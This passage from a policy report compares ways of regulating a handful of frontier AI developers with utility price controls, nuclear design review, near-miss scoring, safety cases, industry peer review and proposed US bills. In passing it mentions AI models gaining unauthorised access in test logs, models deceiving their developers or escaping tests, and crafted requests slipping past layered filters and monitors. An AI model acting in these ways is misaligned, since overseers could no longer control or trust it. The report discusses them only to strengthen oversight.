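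None of the transmission companies appealed against the new price control, although gas distributors did, according to a 2026 legal filing by GEMA, Ofgem's governing authority. The transmission companies may have thought it either fair or generous.

### Letting the company choose its contract

All these methods require the regulator to estimate what a company should spend. In the 1980s the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a regulator could instead get the company to reveal this by offering it a menu of contracts, which requires no comparison with other companies.

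Suppose a job costs an efficient company 80 and an inefficient one 100, and the regulator doesn't know which kind it faces. It lets the company choose between a fixed payment of 95 and reimbursement of whatever it spends. An efficient company takes the fixed payment and gains 15. An inefficient company would lose 5 on the fixed payment, so it chooses reimbursement. The regulator can tell from the choice which kind of company it faces, but it has to let an efficient company keep the 15 to find out.

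A lower fixed payment of 81 might not get the regulator the same information, because a reimbursed company has no reason to work hard. The efficient company could choose reimbursement and let its costs drift up to 100. If this easier life is worth 12 to its managers, they will take the fixed payment only if it is above 92. The payment also has to be below 100, or the inefficient company will take it too.

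| What the regulator offers | Cost to the regulator if the company is efficient | Cost if it is inefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement only | Up to 100 | 100 |
| Fixed payment of 100 only | 100 | 100 |
| Choice between 95 and reimbursement | 95 | 100 |
| What it would pay if it knew the company's type | 80 | 100 |

The menu can fail if the job has to be done twice, because of the ratchet effect. If the efficient company takes the fixed payment of 95 for the first job, the regulator learns that its cost is 80 and will offer only 80 for the second, so the company gains 15 in all. If it chooses reimbursement first and the fixed payment second, it gains 12 and then 15, for a total of 27. To get it to reveal its cost on the first job, the regulator would have to pay more than 107 for that job, and the inefficient company would take that offer too. The regulator could instead make a binding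 promise to keep offering 95 for the second job, which would bring the efficient company's total gain to 30.

Ofgem used menus for local electricity networks from 2005 but later dropped them. A real menu is much harder to design than this one, because a company's cost could be almost any amount and the regulator has to guess the likely range.

### What would work for AI developers

A regulator could compare an AI developer's new model with its previous one, but would have to watch for the ratchet effect. Suppose it required each new model to break a safety rule no more often than the last. A developer that cut its violation rate from 10% to 4% could not exceed 4% with its next model, while a rival that had made no effort could stay at 10%. A developer able to reach 2% might therefore stop at 4% to avoid a stricter limit later. The regulator would do better to announce a target several years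 ahead and keep to it, whatever the developer achieves in the meantime.

A developer that has kept an old model can give it today's test, so a regulator can compare old and new models without the effect of changes in the test. Railway regulators can't make the equivalent comparison, because nobody can run the railway of 2015 with today's traffic. Even on the same test, a violation by a more capable model may still be more dangerous.

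Comparing teams inside a developer would work much like comparing Network Rail's maintenance units. An inspector could ask each team what share of its AI agents' activity it reviews, and question any team that reviews far less than the others. There might be a good reason, such as a central safety group reviewing that team's agents. But if the chief executive rushes a release, every team has to rush, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

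Foreign developers are in some ways easier to study than foreign grids. Regulators anywhere can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer. Because these models lag behind the leading American ones, the fairest comparison is with older American models of similar ability. A downloaded model comes without the filters and monitoring its developer runs on its own computers, so these tests compare models but not companies' safeguards. To compare internal practices, regulators in several countries would have to pool confidential data, as European energy regulators did, which American and Chinese officials would probably be reluctant to do.

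A benchmark based on an imaginary careful developer would be even harder to defend in court than Sweden's imaginary networks. Swedish officials at least knew what an electrical transformer costs and does, but nobody can yet calculate how safe an AI system would be from a list of safety measures. Line-by-line review is more promising because it needs no comparators and is practical with only three or four developers. An AI regulator would still depend on the developers' own evidence, though, and would have far less settled engineering knowledge than Ofgem to help it question that evidence.

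### Why a menu can't price a catastrophe

A menu could work for safety measures whose results a regulator can check. For example, a developer might choose between two arrangements. The first would require its monitoring system to catch 95% of the dangerous actions that inspectors plant, with a large fine for failure but only four inspections a year. The second would require it to catch 80%, with inspections every week. A developer with a good monitoring system would probably choose the first.

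Suppose a regulator tried the same approach with catastrophes. A safe developer has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a dangerous developer has a 1% chance. Each can accept close supervision, which costs $200 million a year in staff time and delays, or avoid supervision and pay $50 billion if a catastrophe happens. The expected penalty is $50 million a year for the safe developer and $500 million for the dangerous one. In theory, the safe developer would risk the penalty and the dangerous one would choose supervision.

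Letting developers choose between supervision and a penalty for catastrophe fails if they can't pay the penalty. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion, the expected penalty falls to $10 million a year for the safe developer and $100 million for the dangerous one, so both avoid supervision. The regulator also couldn't check whether a developer had made the right choice. A utility regulator can audit what a company spent on a power line, but in 99 years out of 100 even the dangerous AI developer would have no catastrophe and pay nothing.

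The menu also depends on the company knowing its own type. A grid company has a fair idea of what its work will cost, but an AI developer may be badly wrong about how dangerous its models are. A developer that wrongly believed its models were safe would choose the penalty and escape the supervision it needed.

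## Nuclear vendors, safety cases and peer review

Nuclear regulators have to judge the risk of a catastrophe, often in a reactor that nobody has built yet. They also have few companies to compare, because a handful of vendors design most of the world's more than 400 operating reactors. The vendors sell these reactors to operators, usually electricity companies.

An AI developer resembles a nuclear vendor, its model a reactor design, and each running copy of the model a single reactor. The leading developers also run their own models for customers, which is the plant operator's job. An AI regulator can therefore learn both from how nuclear regulators approve a design and from how officials and the industry watch working plants.

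### One reactor design's path through the regulators

Rolls-Royce SMR, a British vendor, has one design, a 470-megawatt reactor that it plans to build mostly in factories. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that the first three British units will go to Wylfa, in Wales, where there may be room for eight. The Czech utility ČEZ plans to install up to 3 gigawatts, or about six reactors. A mistake in the design could therefore be repeated in more than a dozen reactors.

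Britain checks new reactor designs through its Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The main regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and environmental agencies check the effects of radioactive waste and other pollution. A vendor applies to the government, which decides whether to ask the regulators to begin. The government asked them to assess X-energy's Xe-100 reactor in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). ONR's *Active assessments* gives the dates of the Rolls-Royce SMR assessment.

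| Step | When | What the regulators do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2022 to March 2023 | Agree with the vendor what to assess and when |
| 2 | April 2023 to July 2024 | Look for fundamental problems with the design |
| 3 | From August 2024, with 29 months planned | Examine the detailed evidence |

ONR expected the whole process to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. The vendor submits its safety claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. It must also answer public comments, which the regulators can take into account. ONR concentrates on the parts of the design that matter most for safety or look least familiar, rather than repeating every calculation. It questions the vendor's engineers and sometimes hires specialists to redo an analysis independently.

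After Step 2, ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* reported no fundamental safety shortfall, provided the company could supply enough supporting evidence. That is a large condition because most of the detailed work comes in Step 3.

The vendor pays for the regulators' time. NucNet's *Small Modular Reactors* reports that the design has received £210 million from the government and £280 million from private investors. ONR has to judge a reactor that its own government has helped fund and has chosen to build.

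The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) fully accepted four reactor designs, each from a different vendor, between 2012 and 2022. It could judge each design without comparing it to similar ones because it was testing the vendor's reasoning. However, this method took years. A 57-month wait for approval is practical for a reactor that should run for at least 60 years, but an AI developer that releases a model every four months would release 14 in that time.

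### Quicker licences in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying to work much faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to set deadlines, including one of 18 months for deciding whether a new reactor can be built and operated, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

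In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. The older rules assumed reactors would be cooled by ordinary water, so vendors of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that applicants under Part 53 must present a "defensible safety case" with measures of risk, and that the rules rely less on detailed design requirements. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs might halve.

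One of the changes that followed in the autumn lets vendors support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors, as long as they identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). An AI regulator could similarly accept tests of an earlier model if the developer explained how the new one differed, though the developer may not know which differences affect safety.

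The NRC also aims to finish most hearings at which opponents contest a licence in about a year. These hearings often used to take several years. It is also limiting the work of its independent committee of safety experts to novel or especially important questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This narrower role saves time when a vendor submits a familiar design, but it would save little in frontier AI, where nearly every important model is novel.

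The NRC says its safety standards haven't changed. Serious accidents are so rare that nobody will be able to tell from accident counts, for decades, whether the faster reviews are as good as the old ones.

### Multiplying through a chain of failures

Engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a meltdown before one happens. They list the failures that would have to happen together, estimate how likely each is, and multiply the probabilities.

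Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a one in ten chance that the crew can't restore power before the reactor's core melts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a meltdown from this cause is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or once in 500,000 years. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the NRC requires designs to show an expected frequency of large core melts below one in 10,000 years, so the plant seems to pass easily.

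But the same bad fuel or the same flood could stop both generators. If p is the chance that one generator fails and s is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

| Share of generator failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail | Expected time between meltdowns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 500,000 years |
| 10% | 0.23% | 86,000 years |
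| 50% | 1.0% | 20,000 years |
| All | 2% | 10,000 years |

Extra equipment doesn't help much against failures that share a cause. If the generators failed independently, a third one would lengthen the 500,000 years to 25 million. If 10% of failures hit every generator at once, a third one would lengthen the 86,000 years only to about 100,000. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

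This method suits an industry with few vendors because it relies on data about individual parts rather than on past disasters. Operators regularly test their generators, for example, so they have records of thousands of starts even if no plant of a particular design has ever melted down.

The same arithmetic could mislead an AI developer. If a dangerous request has to get past the model's own training, a filter and a monitoring system, and each independently misses one such request in 100, all three will miss only one in a million. But if the developer built all three from similar models, a cleverly worded request that gets past one may get past the others. An attacker, unlike a broken generator, can also keep trying until something works and then use it every time. The true figure could be much closer to one in 100 than to one in a million.

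The calculation also leaves out any chain of failures that nobody has thought of. Nuclear engineers have spent more than half a century studying how reactors fail, but AI researchers don't yet agree on a list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, let alone on how likely each one is.

### Scoring near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same vendor, and about half of the core melted. The plant's operators hadn't received a clear warning about the Davis-Besse event.

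The NRC now scores events like the one at Davis-Besse using precursor analysis, which takes the failures that happened as given and calculates the chance that the other failures needed for a meltdown would have followed. Suppose the plant in the earlier example loses outside power and one generator fails, but the other starts. A meltdown would have required the second generator to fail too (a probability of 0.02) and the crew not to restore power (0.1), so the event scores 0.002, or one in 500. If 10% of generator failures have a common cause, the score rises to about one in 86, because the first failure makes the second more likely.

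The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Regulators can also add up the scores to estimate the rate of meltdowns, even if none has happened. For example, a total score of 0.05 over 1,000 reactor-years would suggest roughly one meltdown every 20,000 reactor-years. If regulators knew only that those 1,000 reactor-years had passed without a meltdown, they could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate was probably below one in about 330 reactor-years.

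*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends learning from near misses in AI too, and having auditors check whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. There are plenty of near misses to study, such as the three cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its test logs. But nobody can calculate how likely any of them was to become a catastrophe. A regulator could start with a cruder score, based on how many safeguards failed and how many were left. An intrusion that only the victim noticed would then rank as more serious than one that the developer's own monitoring stopped.

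### Making the firm argue its case

British nuclear regulators have formally used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case requires the firm to argue that its design is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the design is dangerous or specify every test in advance.

Suppose a developer claims that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of a pathogen attack. It might argue that the model contains little information on the subject, that filters block what it does contain, and that staff would notice an attempt to bypass the filters. The developer would need evidence for each point. The regulator could challenge the weakest one, for example by asking whether the testers had tried hard enough to extract the information from the model.

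*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares safety cases with specific rules and concludes that neither is always better. Safety cases work better when good rules are hard to write, the firm knows much more than the regulator, the risk is high and the firm can afford the work. They also work better when only a few developers have to submit them, because then the total cost is low and the regulator can review each one promptly and thoroughly.

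The more developers there are, the more specialists a regulator needs to review their safety cases. If ten specialists need four months to review a case, and four developers each submit three models a year, the regulator needs 40 specialists. With 40 developers it would need 400, and would probably have to skim the cases or use standard rules instead. The argument for safety cases therefore gets weaker if frontier AI becomes cheaper and more companies can build it.

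The main weakness of safety cases is that they depend on the regulator's own judgement, and this remains true when there are few developers. That leaves room for favours, and a regulator that relies on firms to explain what good safety looks like may never learn to judge that for itself. Safety cases can also be long and secret, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

A badly made safety case can give people false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company already wants to do.

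Feakins and colleagues worry about AI safety cases because researchers usually write them once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engineer's argument would start with decisions made while designing the plane and continue until it went out of service, rather than rest only on the plane not having crashed in tests. Feakins and colleagues would similarly want an AI developer to consider, for example, whether to change a model's training to limit what it knows about weapons.

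Developers could address this criticism by starting their safety cases earlier. The lack of agreed failure models is harder to fix. A vendor can argue from the known strength of steel, but nobody has an equivalent theory of when a trained model will deceive its developer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* accepts that full safety cases aren't yet possible for models much more advanced than today's. A rule that developers may not proceed without a convincing case would then require them to stop. If the regulator instead accepts the best case anyone can write, the rule provides much less protection.

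### Inspectors at every plant

Once a reactor is running, the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at the site. They can walk into the control room without notice, watch repairs and compare what they see with the company's records. The United States has only about 54 working nuclear plants, so this takes a little over 100 inspectors.

In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with others, cut the hours of routine inspection by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the changes by pointing to 25 years of improving performance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that resident inspectors will no longer carry out five inspection procedures that had rarely found problems, though other procedures will cover the most important parts of those five.

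A procedure that rarely finds problems may be useless, or it may be preventing them. With 54 plants, the NRC could have dropped the five procedures at a random half and compared the two groups after a few years. An AI regulator with three developers couldn't run a useful version of that experiment.

### Inspection by other operators

American nuclear operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that another accident might end the industry. One chief executive told the others that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the self-regulation that followed with a surprising improvement in safety.

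INPO's review teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators. They examine a plant's equipment, procedures, training and management, then brief the company's chief executive in person. INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews by 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012).

Each year INPO also gathered the chief executives together and showed them every company's rating, from one (best) to five (worst). One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO kept the ratings secret from the public, with good reason. It had at first sent its full reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors had softened their language to avoid upsetting powerful members. They wrote more frankly once only the plant's owner could read the report.

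Plant owners also face financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every US reactor owner has to contribute. Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, argues in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account.

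The best-known test of INPO's influence was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose managers resisted its criticisms for years. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then formed a panel of industry figures, whose harsh report led the owner's board to replace the company's top managers. Their replacements made the changes INPO wanted. Peer pressure may have worked so well because a regulator with the power to shut the plant had acted first.

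American reactors produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, and unplanned shutdowns became rarer. Taylor and Wolak consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a major cause of this improvement, but also mention stricter regulation, mergers and stronger financial incentives. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

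INPO also failed to catch one of the industry's worst near misses. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's resident inspectors had missed the damage too.

### Peer pressure among three rivals

INPO had about 25 operators to draw on in 2012, and for most of its history they were regional monopolies with little to lose by sharing their methods with one another. The leading AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would learn things at Anthropic that would be useful to OpenAI, and a private meeting of three chief executives to discuss one another's safety practices could raise competition-law concerns.

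With only three developers, a rival might also gain from another's accident. Suppose an accident at developer A drives away customers worth $20 billion a year, who divide equally among the other developers, and leads to new rules that cost each of those developers $5 billion a year. With two rivals, each gains $10 billion in sales and comes out $5 billion ahead, but with 17 rivals, each gains only about $1.2 billion and ends up $3.8 billion worse off. Having fewer firms can weaken the shared fear of an accident at any one of them, which made INPO work.

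That would change if an accident turned people against AI altogether. Taylor and Wolak think nuclear operators feared one another's mistakes partly because there are other ways to make electricity, so governments could close every plant. They think banks fear one another's mistakes less because the economy can't do without banks. AI may be becoming less like nuclear power and more like banking in this respect, as more people and companies depend on it.

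Finding impartial reviewers would also be a problem. If two developers inspect each other in alternate years, they may go easy on each other or use the inspections to cause trouble. A permanent staff with no ties to any developer would avoid this, though it would no longer really be peer review. Private grades might still be useful, since a chief executive who dismisses criticism from campaigners may take it more seriously from people who do the same work. A government regulator would need to see the grades and have the power to act on them, because three firms could easily agree to tolerate a weakness they all shared.

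### When every reactor has the same flaw

France is an example of how similar reactors can fail together. In 2021 it had 56 working reactors, all run by the utility EDF, which had built them in a few standard series. The standard designs made it easier to learn from experience, and Taylor and Wolak cite research that found France reached high operating efficiency earlier than the United States, where utilities had bought many different designs.

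In late 2021, inspectors checking the Civaux 1 reactor for another kind of damage found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the core. The cause was stress corrosion, which engineers had thought this steel would resist. EDF soon found similar cracks at Civaux 2, which has the same design, and shut the other two reactors in the series, at Chooz. According to ASNR's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2*, earlier checks at Chooz had also picked up signals, but inspectors had classed them as spurious.

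The problem then appeared at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series of 12 reactors. By May 2022 EDF had 12 reactors shut for corrosion checks. About a third of the fleet went offline for inspections and repairs between 2021 and 2023, according to Energy Market Price's *Potential defects identified in French nuclear reactors* (2025).

None of this caused an accident, but the safety margin was sometimes thin. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), an official account for American regulators, reports 972 weld inspections and 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. One at Penly 1 was 23 millimetres deep, most of the way through the pipe. The layout of the pipes seemed to explain many of the cracks, but the deepest were in welds that builders had repaired during construction. The French regulator still didn't fully understand the causes.

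The nuclear regulator required EDF to check every repaired weld, to sample heavily from the pipes that seemed most at risk, and to take a smaller sample from the others in case the theory about which pipes were at risk was wrong. AI regulators could do the same when a model misbehaves, by searching hardest where they expect the problem and still testing a few places where they don't.

Copies of an AI model are far more alike than French reactors, which were welded by different people. A trick that gets past the safeguards on one copy will usually work on all of them. EDF took years to repair its reactors. An AI developer can correct every copy on its own computers within hours, but it can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded.

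If a flaw takes longer to fix, the developer may have to switch the model off everywhere at once. Hospitals and other important users would then need a replacement. An older model from the same developer might have the same flaw, so a rival's model would be safer, but there are only two rivals among the leading developers.

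## Proposed regulators for a handful of developers

The United States has no federal regulator dedicated to frontier AI. Three bills in Congress would create one inside the Commerce Department. Other proposals would have the industry fund a regulator under government supervision, or have the government license private organisations to check developers.

### Government evaluators inside each developer

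*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the toughest of the three bills. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The bill's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

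Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent verification organisations would do the testing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this choice for an earlier draft by arguing that private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator.

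None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. This Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, already favours a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. The original FRONTIER Act had several, including Jay Obernolte, who introduced it in July but hasn't formally joined the revised version.

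A public regulator with its own evaluators suits a small industry fairly well. One agency would have access to every leading developer, so it could notice if one of them reviewed far fewer of its agents' logs than the others. It could also afford to inspect each developer closely. According to FedScoop, a draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing centre. That would be $25 million for each of four developers, though CAISI also has other work to fund. Congress would provide the money, so no developer could threaten to withhold it.

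A threat to block a new model is also more credible than a threat to close the company, because customers could keep using the old model. Rivals would gain some time on the developer, but their models would have to pass the same tests.

The SAFE AI Act's most ambitious power would be harder to use. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the company was obeying a limit of twice that rate. The bill would also allow limits on the inputs to development, and a limit on computing power would be easier to check.

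Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. A developer that releases a model every four months would release four in that time. Until the permanent standards took effect, the government would have to use emergency orders, which are the part of the bill most likely to single out one company.

In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. The companies called these decisions excessive, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). LawAI takes no position on whether the controls on Fable were wise, but objects that officials improvised them from powers not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process.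 A standard published in advance would at least let a developer argue that its model complied.

The FRONTIER Act sets no federal standard, so a regulator would have fewer rules to apply equally across developers. But the June draft it descends from included a useful protection against capture. State attorneys general could have opted to receive all the non-public information that developers gave the federal government, and could have enforced the law themselves. If the federal regulator had become too friendly with three companies, officials in several states would have had the evidence to notice.

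Developers are trying to influence the result. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in the opinion piece *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Companies in many industries draft bills, but a company that would be one of only three or four regulated under the law has an unusually large stake in its wording. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

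### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator on 14 July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, which writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

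Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. According to Claims Journal (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis wants the industry to pay because the experts and computing power are expensive.

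Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar, an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was partly a response to companies' complaints that the government had treated them inconsistently. This was a change of direction, since earlier in the year the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

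It is unclear what became of the plan. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was in effect already approving models before release, and a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) makes the fullest case for a self-regulatory organisation. Thomas thinks that competition stops developers from being as careful as they would like, and that rules binding all of them would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Under his proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, which would then write the rules. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. Because Congress would have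 authorised the arrangement, developers could agree on safety standards without the antitrust risk they face now.

The Forum could pay market salaries and borrow safety researchers from its members to help write rules. Small rule changes, such as an update to a test, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. Larger ones would need public comment and approval, which would take months instead of years. A developer that released a model without finishing the required tests could be fined, forced to withdraw the model or, in extreme cases, barred from operating.

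A small industry would give the body fewer models to test. If each of four developers released a model every four months and each test took 30 days, the body would test 12 models a year, or about one at a time. With 40 developers, it would test about ten at a time. Releases may bunch together because developers respond to one another, so the body would need some spare capacity.

But a test 30 days before release would miss whatever a developer had already done with the model internally. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use. Hassabis's voluntary stage is also riskier with so few members. One refusal among 3,000 brokerage firms would go almost unnoticed, but one among three leading developers would leave a third of them untested. According to Thomas, xAI is the only major frontier laboratory that doesn't belong to the Forum, so a voluntary body might start without xAI.

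### One member, half the budget

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion. The average member accounts for about $430,000 of that, or 0.03%, so losing one member's payments would not harm FINRA.

Suppose an AI body has four members and a budget of $200 million, and charges them in proportion to revenue.

| Member | Share of members' revenue | Annual fee | Staff the fee pays for, at $400,000 each |
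|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $100 million | 250 |
| B | 30% | $60 million | 150 |
| C | 15% | $30 million | 75 |
| D | 5% | $10 million | 25 |

If A withheld its fee during a dispute over one of its models, the body would lose half its money just when it needed its best people to examine A. A wouldn't have to make the threat openly, because the staff would know that A's fee paid half their salaries. Equal fees would reduce A's share to 25% but raise D's fee fivefold, to $50 million.

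The law could remove most of the leverage A gets from its fee by making the fee compulsory, collecting it a year ahead and banning new releases by any developer that hadn't paid. A reserve of $200 million would let the body operate for two years without A's fee. These measures wouldn't help if A went bankrupt or moved its business abroad permanently.

Voting is harder to fix. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. On a board with four company directors and five independents, the companies could pass any rule they all favored by persuading one independent. Company directors would also vote on decisions about their rivals. If company A's director stepped aside for a decision about A's model, three of the remaining eight directors would work for rivals that might profit from a delay, and those three would need only two independents to win. Company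 directors should therefore vote only on general rules, if they vote at all.

Even general rules can favour one member over another. Thomas suggests that members might have to spend a minimum share of their revenue on safety. At 2%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would have to spend $1 billion, while one with $2 billion would spend $40 million, though its model might be just as dangerous. He argues that rules are unlikely to keep out newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance would add little. That is plausible, but it doesn't address rules that favour one existing developer over another.

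Thomas recognises that a body with "perhaps, a dozen" members would concentrate power, and proposes to counter this with a strong independent presence on the board, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. He also notes that the SEC struggles to follow all the rule changes it has to supervise, and that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. An agency supervising a dozen AI developers would miss much less. This is a good argument for close supervision, but it supports direct oversight by a public regulator equally well.

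In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three AI policy experts accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they compare industry funding to the way companies paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that although FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, the public members' interests can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

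FINRA's examinations of brokerage firms don't produce information of military value, but a test of a frontier model might. If security agencies took control of such findings, the proposed regulator could become an extension of those agencies without the safeguards that usually apply to them. If they stayed out, an enemy might discover a dangerous ability first. Like Wills, the three experts also worry that the regulator would attract spies.

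The article also objects that allied governments may not accept a body that American companies pay for, and that the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy. It adds that outside testers now see only what a company allows, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, and a model can change after it passes. Having few developers makes access easier to organise but doesn't make the models easier to test.

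The three experts recommend splitting the work so that funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This suits a small industry well because if developer A withheld its money, the tests might slow down, but A would have no influence over what counts as passing.

### Licensed private certifiers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a scheme without a central regulator of this kind. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, which would audit it every year. In return, the developer would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it could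 still face a lawsuit if one of its models escaped from a test and harmed someone.

Ball wants the private bodies to compete because he thinks a single regulator tends to become slower and more expensive, and because nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI. The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could cancel a negligent body's licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection at once. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that tolerated careless clients.

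The strength of that threat depends on how many clients a body has. If it has ten, each has to worry about the other nine, so each has a strong interest in strict auditing. If there is only one client, the penalty falls on that client alone. Thomas makes a similar criticism of private bodies with few members, and thinks they would need a minimum size. But in an industry of four developers, a minimum of three members would leave room for only one body, which would end the competition that Ball wants.

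*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring every developer to hire a licensed private regulator, an idea Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make a biological weapon easier to build than it already is with other tools, and the private regulators would work out how to test for it. Hadfield thinks the government could supervise these regulators more easily than it could supervise developers, partly because there would probably be fewer regulators than developers.

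This is true in a large industry, but with four developers there might be only two private regulators. The government would also struggle to judge them by results. If a regulator had two clients and no catastrophes in five years, its record would cover only ten firm-years. By the rule of three, that record can't rule out a 30% annual risk of catastrophe for each client.

### Few auditors and few clients

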